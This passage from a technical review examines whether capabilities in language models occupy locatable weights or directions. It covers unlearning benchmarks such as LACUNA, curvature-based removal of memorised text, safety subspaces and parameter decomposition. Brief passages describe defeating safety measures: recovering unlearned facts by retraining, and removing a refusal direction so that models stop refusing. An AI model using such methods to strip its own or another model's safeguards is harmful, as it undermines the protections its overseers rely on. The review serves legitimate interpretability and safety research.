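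The edits to the lookup layers were also harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. As controls, they also tried random components and random feed-forward layers, and report that the results support the same conclusions.

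The advantage was less clear on other tasks. On the task that changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most selections of components performed about equally well. The relearning result comes only from the task with 16 or 64 athletes, because relearning was too easy on the whole-sport task and too hard on CounterFact, regardless of which components were edited.

Guo and colleagues also found that probes on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly after causal-tracing edits, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers. Part of this difference may reflect each edit's position in the network, because an edit cannot affect the vectors in earlier layers. Guo and colleagues had also used probes to select the lookup layers for this task, which makes probes a less independent test of the result.

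Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, offer some independent support. In the weights of two models, they identified vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly just suppressed them while the model was answering. Removing the vectors erased the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

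The results of Guo and colleagues conflict less with those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues also found that selecting components by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. The lookup layers show their clearest advantages when the question changes format or the model is trained further, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested neither. Their random rows might have left as much hidden information as the second repair did in the two-weight model.

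The random selections are also spread across the whole network. A random 10% of all rows includes about 10% of the rows in the lookup layers, wherever those layers are, so training can change the lookup stage without anyone having located it. Training can't do this when a method selects only a few late components.

### Planting information in known weights

If located weights do no better than random ones, the search may have failed, or the location may not matter for the intervention. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a model in which they know where the capability is located.

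In 2024, Chang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, called INJ. They chose a percentage of the neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only those neurons until the model had memorised certain passages. They could then score a search method by how well it recovered the chosen neurons. A companion benchmark, DEL, covers passages that a model memorised in ordinary training, whose true location is unknown. It tests a search method by removing the neurons it locates and measuring what the model forgets.

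*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) reports that methods adapted from pruning were promising for finding the neurons important to a memorized passage. But removing the neurons located for one passage often damaged the model's memory of others, and some also contributed to general language tasks. The neurons are therefore not specific to the passage, though they may be necessary for it.

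Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted facts in known weights to test whether knowing the true location helps unlearning. They first trained all of a model's weights on the TOFU facts it should retain. They then trained only a random 10% of the feed-forward rows on the facts it should later forget. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by training either the planted rows, which simulates a perfect search for where the facts are stored, or an equally large random set of other rows.

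The table shows the area under the forgetting and retention curve, averaged over five runs. Of the four objectives for removing facts, WGA directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal vectors towards a random direction.

| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B: planted | Llama-3.1-8B: random | OLMo-2-7B: planted | OLMo-2-7B: random |
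|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted rows did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With five runs and standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.030, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

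These objectives only specify how the final answers or some internal vectors should change, so they may give training no reason to restore the planted rows to their earlier values. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore also trained the output of every feed-forward layer to match that of the model before planting. Even then, random rows could reproduce the earlier outputs about as well as the planted rows could. A search that fails to beat random weights on these tests may therefore still have found the right location, since the true location doesn't beat them either.

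### LACUNA's scattered weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built *LACUNA*, the largest planted test, from open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, then checked which weights various unlearning methods changed.

They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. These included nearly all weights outside the input embeddings and the last two layers. When a training example came from group $g$, it could change only that group's weights:

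$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i^{(g)}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 if weight $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Training also mixed in ordinary text, which could change every weight. This preserved the models' general abilities, an advantage over INJ, which trained the chosen neurons on the planted passages alone. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the profiles reliably.

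The task is to forget profiles from three of the groups, whose planted weights make up 15% of the eligible ones, and retain profiles from the other three. Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods and one with access to the true location:

- SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that needs no reference model. It can change the whole model.
- AlphaEdit changes the feed-forward output matrices in five early and middle layers, in directions intended to leave other knowledge intact.
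- MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules in which the facts to forget and the facts to retain need different changes.
- OracleGrad knows which weights hold the facts to forget and can change only those. It raises the loss on these facts and lowers it on the retained ones.

To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much unlearning changed it or how far unlearning reversed the change from planting. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several such scores and reported the best result for each method.

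The table shows results for email addresses. "Forget" and "retain" give the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly, so a good method scores low on "forget" and high on "retain". The MMLU column shows the change in score, in percentage points, on a test of general knowledge.

| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: retain | 7B: forget | 7B: retain | 7B: MMLU | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
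| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the three existing methods was much better than chance at changing the planted weights, in either model or for any type of personal detail. SimNPO did best, with a precision of up to 0.516.

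These low scores partly reflect the way Boglioni and colleagues planted the information. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, but the planted weights are scattered at random, so every large matrix contains roughly the same share of them and no choice of matrices could be precise. Precision was no higher when Boglioni and colleagues measured it within the parts that each method could change.

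The searches for adherence and noise robustness would face the same problem, because they select entire matrices or neurons. Even a search that worked well on natural capabilities would score about 0.5 on LACUNA if it could only choose units of this size. A fairer test would plant information in complete neurons or attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues tried this while designing LACUNA, and the models memorised about as well as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights for the final benchmark because these require no assumptions about the model's architecture.

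### Does precision predict successful unlearning?

By the table's measure, MemFlex did as well as OracleGrad at making the 7B model forget some email addresses and retain others, although its precision was no better than chance. But OracleGrad left the average probability of the full correct answers for retained addresses at 99.9%, while MemFlex reduced it almost to zero, even though the model still ranked the right token first at each step.

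Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten details could resurface. They briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people's details, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the fewest profiles leaked after OracleGrad, followed by SimNPO, while many leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. They conclude that precise unlearning is linked to real erasure, and that imprecise methods may only hide the information.

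There are exceptions. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The three existing methods also had nearly identical precision but very different results, so something other than precision must explain the differences.

OracleGrad is the only precise method in the comparison, but it also has its own training objective and can change only 15% of the eligible weights, which might limit the damage wherever those weights are. Boglioni and colleagues did not compare it with the same objective applied to a random set of weights of equal size. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made that comparison but did not test whether the facts returned after further training. An experiment that did both would show whether using the true location keeps the facts from returning.

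### A known location and the best place to train

Even when a search finds the planted location, that location may not be the best place to intervene. Qian and colleagues planted 36 synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter. Their search identified where a fact was stored with a precision of 0.98, on the same scale as in LACUNA. They then tried to remove each fact by training either the model's own weights or an adapter. Training an adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and the better place to train was where the fact was stored for only 17.

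The 17 matches mostly reflect the adapter's advantage, so they are weak evidence that storage location is irrelevant. The facts came in 18 pairs, so presumably half were stored in each place. If so, 35 wins for the adapter can only produce 17 or 19 matches, regardless of which facts were stored where. The experiment does show that a general difference between two ways of training can outweigh the advantage of knowing the location, but it provides much less evidence about choosing between two sets of neurons that researchers train in the same way.

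Qian and colleagues propose scoring weights by what the planned update would do. If $u$ is the direction of that update, a small step of size $\eta$ on a group of weights $G$ changes a loss $\ell$ by about

$$-\eta\sum_{i\in G}u_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i} .$$

They calculate this for the facts to forget, the facts to retain and other behaviour they want to protect. A group of weights scores highly if the update is expected to cause forgetting with little damage elsewhere. The score depends on the unlearning objective as well as the facts. Equally large sets of weights selected for NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only about 14%.

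On the TOFU data, this score, combined with a later chance to revise the selection, beat WAGLE by 0.136 under NPO and 0.298 under SimNPO, but it beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007. Those last two margins are weak evidence of any advantage because they are small and the comparison combines results from separate evaluations.

Qian and colleagues also ran their method on LACUNA's 7B model, scoring each method by how much the model forgot minus the damage caused. Their method averaged higher than the three methods they selected for comparison under both NPO and SimNPO. With the objective that OracleGrad uses, the ranking depended on which facts the test used. All eight competing methods did better on birth cities, but Qian and colleagues' method won most of the comparisons on the other three types of detail. Without birth cities, it led the strongest competitor by 0.01, but it trailed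 by 0.86 when they repeated the runs with new random seeds.

### From planted facts to behaviours

Planted facts may be stored differently from facts learned naturally. Ordinary training can change every weight, whereas LACUNA's examples had to fit into 5% of them. Boglioni and colleagues found that models memorised more when they could use all their weights, and acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised. Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose to plant in 10% of the rows partly because the model then learned about as well as with full training. They caution that their results may not carry over to models trained in the usual way.

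Natural memorisation of longer texts seems to be especially spread out. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), reviewing earlier research, describes memorised paragraphs as depending on many triggers in the preceding text, with general language ability filling the gaps.

 

A behaviour is also a different kind of target from a fact. A single question can show whether the model knows one person's email address, but noise robustness has to work for any question and any irrelevant document. A search that could find an email address might still be unable to separate noise robustness from adherence.

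INJ, LACUNA and the experiments by Lee, Hwang and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues all plant facts or passages of text. None plants a behaviour such as adherence or noise robustness, so they can't show how accurate the searches for these two behaviours are.

Such a test could in principle use the masking technique in LACUNA. Researchers could let examples of adherence change only one random set of neurons and examples of noise robustness change only another, while ordinary text changed all of them. They would first need to confirm that resetting one set to its earlier values removed the improvement in the behaviour assigned to that set and left the other improvement intact. They could then run the searches and count how many of the planted neurons each search found.

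The result would be harder to interpret than with invented facts. A model can't know the email address of a person who doesn't exist, but most models can already follow documents and ignore irrelevant text to some extent. A search could find the neurons behind this existing ability and still score badly, because the test would count only the neurons the researchers had trained.

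## Comparing directions in weight space

If we test with planted neurons, we still assume that a capability occupies whole neurons. It might instead occupy a direction in weight space, spread over many weights. Searches that score weights, neurons or matrices one at a time can miss such a direction, even when only one capability uses it.

Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$. Nine in ten inputs are $(1, 1)$ and require behaviour A, which is an output of 3. The rest are $(1, -1)$ and require behaviour B, which is an output of 1. Both weights contribute to every output, so deleting either one changes both behaviours.

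The inputs reveal a better division. Averaging the products of the two inputs gives their covariance matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal contains the average squared inputs, which are the same for both weights. A weight-by-weight score uses no other information about the inputs. The off-diagonal 0.8 means that the two inputs usually have the same sign. The eigenvectors of the matrix are the directions that it scales without turning, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. Here the eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.2.

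The weights $(2, 1)$ equal 1.5 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. Dropping the second part leaves weights of $(1.5, 1.5)$, which still give 3 for behaviour A but now give 0 for behaviour B. This requires no labelled inputs. The two behaviours separate completely here because their inputs are at right angles.

### Ranking directions by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied this idea to text that language models had memorised word for word. Their method has four steps:

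1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each feed-forward matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $x$ going in and the gradients $g$ at the output, and averaged the products into two covariance matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. These are the two tables that K-FAC uses to approximate curvature.
2. They found the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$, and rewrote the matrix in terms of them. The number $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$ measures how strongly $W$ turns the input pattern $v_j$ into the output pattern $u_i$.
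3. They ranked these components by estimated curvature, which is the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ of the eigenvalues of $u_i$ and $v_j$.
4. They kept the highest-ranked components until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature. They then set the rest to zero and converted the result back into ordinary weights: $W'=\sum_{\text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. With a threshold of 60%, only the first is kept, because 12 is 60% of the total of 20. Merullo and colleagues used this threshold on two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

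Looking for memorised text among the low-curvature components makes sense because the ranking uses curvature averaged over many examples, which places widely used directions above rarely used ones. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, so that a small change to the weights can ruin the model's recall, but different examples are sensitive to different directions. If each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, the average is 1. If one memorised passage has a curvature of 50 along a direction that no other example uses, the average there is only 0.05.

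The model's activations fit this account. At layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

### Less recitation, and worse arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and on historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. They compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet (BSN) learns which individual weights to remove by training on memorised passages. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into simple pieces ordered by strength, then removes the weakest.

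The table shows the percentage of texts the models still recited exactly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | 7B: training passages | 7B: quotations | 7B: perplexity | 1B: quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 | 98.5 |
| BSN | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 | 57.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 | 27.7 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 | 39.6 |

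Removing individual weights suppressed passages like those used to choose the weights, but left most of the quotations intact. Removing directions suppressed both. However, the methods differ in more than whether they remove weights or directions. BSN chose its weights using particular memorised passages, while the curvature method used such passages only to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

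The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit on the larger model, although it doesn't use curvature to rank directions. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the smaller model, and it also did better on an image classifier that had learned wrong labels for 10% of its training images. Both edits reduced the share of these images given the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit.

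The edit affected the 7B model's other abilities very unevenly. The next table shows the share of its original accuracy that the edited model kept, as a range for each kind of test.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

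In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a difficult general test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Its factual accuracy fell most on rarer types of facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

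The gap between the second and third rows matters for models that answer from documents. Models seem to depend mostly on widely used directions when they read an answer from a supplied text, and more on rarely used ones when they recall it. An edit of this kind might therefore leave adherence to the document intact but weaken robustness to noise, if robustness means giving the remembered answer after an irrelevant document. The tests can't confirm this, because the supplied texts supported the correct answer and did not contradict the model's memory.

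As with the grafted models, these percentages don't allow for correct guesses, which could make some reasoning tasks look more robust than they are.

The edit weakened recitation, recall and arithmetic together, so it did not isolate any one of them. The ranking orders directions by how widely the model uses them, and several capabilities can rely on the less widely used ones. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the removed directions might perform precise arithmetic rather than store memorised sums.

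### Directions that carry both safety and mathematics

A different approach starts from the weight changes that training for a particular behaviour produces. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the main directions of these changes form a "safety subspace". They restrict later training relative to this subspace so that the model stays safe but keeps what it learns from that training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

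They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which its developer had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. SVD then gave the main directions of this difference. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, the part of a later weight change $\Delta$ that lies within them is

$$\tilde\Delta=U_kU_k^\top\Delta .$$

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay within the chosen directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the change from training on harmful answers and little of the change from training on mathematics.

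The two changes did not differ in this way when measured by size. For both kinds of training, the fraction of the change within the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, and random directions contained just as much. But the main alignment directions increased both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness more than the same number of random directions did, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training is effective along these directions.

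The scores in their appendix seem less even. The table below shows the share of fine-tuning's full effect that remained when they kept half of the directions. On Llama-2-7B, for example, fine-tuning raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. With only the alignment directions, it rose to 2.61, 52% of the full increase.

| Model | Mathematics: alignment directions | Mathematics: random directions | Harm: alignment directions | Harm: random directions |
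|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The advantage of the alignment directions over random ones was larger for harm than for mathematics in four of the five models, and about the same for both in the fifth. These differences are imprecise, because the accuracies are rounded to the nearest percentage point and fine-tuning raised some of them by only seven points. The alignment directions are clearly involved in both behaviours, but they could be moderately more involved in one than the other.

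The second test measured whether removing these directions could counteract the harmful examples in a dataset of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together, so removal did not selectively reduce harmfulness. This is hard to check against the published scores because the table's caption describes keeping the directions. The scores also rise with the number of directions, which fits keeping them better than removing them.

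Several checks support this conclusion. General knowledge and the rate of refusing harmless questions stayed almost constant in the two models checked, so the changes in harmfulness were not side effects of a generally degraded or overcautious model. Projecting one layer at a time revealed no layer where safety could be separated from mathematics. The results were also similar when Ponkshe and colleagues trained a base model specifically for safety and used that weight change in place of the developer's.

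### What the overlap of subspaces can miss

The top directions of one weight change might simply be the wrong place to look. For their third test, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different weight changes with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)} ,$$

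where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the highest of the three pairs in any layer of the five models, although a safety subspace should appear in both because they push safety in opposite directions. In the layers about 70% and 85% of the way through the models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. This may be because both runs started from the same aligned model and used the same short procedure, while the alignment change came from a developer's much longer training. That explanation does not fit the models trained specifically for safety, where safety and mathematics overlapped most.

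Two behaviours can change independently even when their directions overlap heavily, as long as the overlap is not complete. In a two-weight model where one behaviour has inputs of $(1, 1)$ and another has inputs of $(1, 0)$, the directions have an overlap of 0.5. A change along $(1, -1)$ still affects only the second behaviour, and a change along $(0, 1)$ affects only the first.

Even complete overlap in this test might not mean that two weight changes are similar, because the formulas compare only one side of each matrix. In the usual storage format, the columns of $U_k$ are output patterns, not input patterns. Suppose harmful training changes a matrix so that input pattern $a$ produces output pattern $u$, and mathematics training changes it so that a perpendicular input pattern $b$ also produces $u$. The weight changes $ua^\top$ and $ub^\top$ are then perpendicular, but the measured overlap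 is 1. The components of Merullo and colleagues avoid this problem because each one specifies both an input and an output pattern.

In the fourth test, Ponkshe and colleagues passed 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations from each set. All pairs overlapped more than chance would explain, and the two harmful sets were not always the most similar pair.

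This test could miss a direction that strongly affects behaviour but accounts for little of the variation. If two sets of prompts each vary along 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction could still determine whether the model refuses. Earlier work on activations found a single direction whose removal stops refusals and whose addition causes the model to refuse harmless requests.

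Ponkshe and colleagues accept such findings as evidence of local control, meaning that a direction works in one trained model on certain prompts. They argue that this does not show a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. Their claim covers only linear subspaces, so all four tests could miss a safety mechanism that combines directions non-linearly.

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who stopped most refusals by removing only the parts of the safety directions orthogonal to the directions for ordinary instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of the alignment change without excluding any. Both results could hold if the strongest directions serve many behaviours while weaker ones serve mainly refusals.

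### A shared subspace by assumption

In contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present shared directions as an opportunity in *Two Birds with One Stone*. Their method, SPACE, aims to improve factuality (agreement with known facts) and faithfulness (consistency with the context and the user's intent) by editing a region of activation space that they believe serves both. They offer a proof that such a region must exist.

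The proof treats the activations for each property as a set, $F_{\text{fact}}$ and $F_{\text{faith}}$. It assumes that both sets are non-empty, closed and convex (a convex set contains every point on the line between any two of its members). It then adds a stronger assumption. For every $v$ in $F_{\text{fact}}$, every $u$ in $F_{\text{faith}}$ and every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 inclusive, the mixture

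$$\lambda v+(1-\lambda)u$$

belongs to both sets.

With $\lambda=1$, the mixture is $v$, so every member of $F_{\text{fact}}$ also belongs to $F_{\text{faith}}$. With $\lambda=0$, it is $u$, so every member of $F_{\text{faith}}$ also belongs to $F_{\text{fact}}$. The assumption therefore implies that the two sets are identical. This is already stronger than the conclusion, which is only that the sets share a point, so the rest of the proof is unnecessary.

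Without this assumption, the conclusion can be false. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are both closed and convex, but they have no number in common. Finding out whether real activations resemble this case requires measuring them.

As Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on factual questions, two-dimensional plots of its activations increasingly showed separate clusters for the factuality and faithfulness data. This is hard to reconcile with a proof that implies the two sets are the same, although a two-dimensional plot can't show whether they overlap in the full space.

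The experiments with SPACE don't depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of every attention head, using correct and incorrect answers, and selected the heads that were informative about both factuality and faithfulness. They then added a learned vector to the output of these heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for factuality, and questions about how events in a text relate to each other for faithfulness. The faithfulness test therefore measures understanding of a text rather than adherence to a retrieved document.

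The table shows the overall score on each test. "Discourse" refers to the questions about events.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B: discourse | LLaMA-2-7B: TruthfulQA | Qwen2-7B: discourse | Qwen2-7B: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 57.6 | 26.5 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuning on discourse | 23.7 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA | 12.7 | 62.5 | 15.2 | 64.6 |
| SPACE | 26.1 | 67.1 | 44.6 | 75.8 |

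Fine-tuning on either dataset improved one score and lowered the other, while SPACE improved both. The choice of heads and vectors matters, because performance fell substantially when Wang and colleagues edited all the heads informative about either property or replaced the learned vectors with random ones.

Finding one vector that improves both factuality and faithfulness is still weak evidence that they share a subspace. Suppose factuality depends only on the first entry of an activation vector and faithfulness only on the second. Adding $(1, 1)$ could improve both, although they share no direction. The researchers could distinguish this case from real sharing by splitting the vector into parts and testing whether any part improves one property alone.

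### Splitting the weights without naming capabilities

Most of these studies begin with a named capability and a dataset meant to elicit it, so an unsuitable dataset can distort the result. Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's weights into components first, and researchers then examine what each component does.

Parameter decomposition aims to find simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate which components an input needed. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in 2025, used smaller components and weakened them by random amounts to test whether they were needed.

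Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each matrix, apart from a small remainder, as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top .$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, responds to one input pattern, $V_c$, and writes one output pattern, $U_c$. It can involve every weight in the matrix, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

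A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). The method tests these estimates by replacing the matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top ,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1 .$$

An essential subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one may take any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths. Only removing all the unnecessary subcomponents at once would be a weaker test, because two of them might have large effects that cancel out.

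There are far too many combinations to try them all. SPD drew them at random, but the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations that cause the largest errors. Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel when all are present. Setting their strengths at random typically causes an error of about 0.3, but the search can find the combination that removes the first 50 and keeps the others, which causes an error of 5.

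The decomposition gave about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. The count is therefore less arbitrary than one set directly by a cut-off.

Many subcomponents spanned more than one of the usual parameter units, such as attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together directed attention to recent tokens in most heads. A search that scored heads one at a time would have split this mechanism across several heads.

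The decomposition is still approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. Scaling each subcomponent down to its estimated importance raised the loss to 2.99, the level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training computation.

### Small subnetworks under adversarial ablation

The adversarial test also casts doubt on small subnetworks that seem to explain a behaviour. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. The first search required only that the selected subcomponents predict "her" when the others were absent. The second also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial changes to the others.

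The table shows the probability of "her" for each selection.

| Search | Subcomponents | Others absent | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are a plausible explanation of the prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others make a pronoun more likely after "lost". They also give the right answer for "The lady lost". Although the six are enough to produce the prediction, they are only a small part of what determines it in the full model. They predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, partly because the selection leaves out subcomponents that favour other words.

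A second example shows how a simple test can misjudge which parts are necessary. The model has to close an angle bracket, and does so with probability 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output at that position from the full model lowers the probability to 0.015, so this part is necessary. But removing the same subcomponents from the selected subnetwork leaves the probability near 1 when everything outside the subnetwork is absent. The probability falls to 0.021 when everything outside is set to adversarial strengths instead.

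Braun and colleagues believe the same problem affects much subnetwork research, because most searches test only one or a few settings of the unselected parts. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts fit this concern, because the grafts worked when the other weights kept their original values but not when those weights were set to zero.

How strong the adversary should be is an open question. An adversary can combine many tiny errors that would rarely coincide in normal use, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, and Braun and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessary. Their decomposition withstood a 20-step search fairly well but failed badly at 160 steps. The count of 150 subcomponents therefore probably depends on the adversary's strength, much as other counts depend on a cut-off.

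Small changes in the input also changed the selection. For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them were also among the 150 for the princess prompt, an overlap of 44% of the two sets combined. Comparing adherence with noise robustness would require a similar baseline from pairs of closely related questions. It would also require a model that can answer from documents, which would probably have to be much larger.

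Some behaviours seem narrow enough to edit through a single direction. Braun and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and edited it so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than this edit, both nearby and in other text. Adapters trained on ten examples had fewer side effects nearby but more elsewhere. Braun and colleagues chose this behaviour because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result is little evidence of how often capabilities have their own directions.

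## Why weights are shared, and training that keeps capabilities apart

Ordinary training does little to keep two capabilities in separate weights. The two often share steps, and a network that learns a step once can use it for both.

### Steps in common

As Xu and colleagues assumed when they trained their entangled matrices, adherence and noise robustness both depend on judging relevance. Suppose a model expresses this judgement as a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and scores the possible answers by

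$$r\,s_{\text{doc}}+(1-r)\,s_{\text{mem}} .$$

Here $s_{\text{doc}}$ favours the document's answer and $s_{\text{mem}}$ favours the remembered one. If $r$ is close to 1 for relevant documents and close to 0 for irrelevant ones, this one number produces both behaviours.

A removal test can also give a misleading result when two behaviours share weights. If deleting the weights that compute $r$ leaves $r$ stuck at 1, the model follows every document, so adherence stays perfect and noise robustness disappears. If $r$ is stuck at 0, the opposite happens. In either case, the test would label the weights as specific to one behaviour, although both behaviours need them.

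### More features than dimensions

Superposition is another cause of sharing. The term describes a layer that represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a place name") than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features with the directions

$$(1,\,0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

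When only the first feature is present, the layer's vector is $(1, 0)$. Measuring it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When the other two features are present together, the vector is $(-1, 0)$ and the measurements are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. But all three features use the first dimension, so a weight that reads from it can affect all of them.

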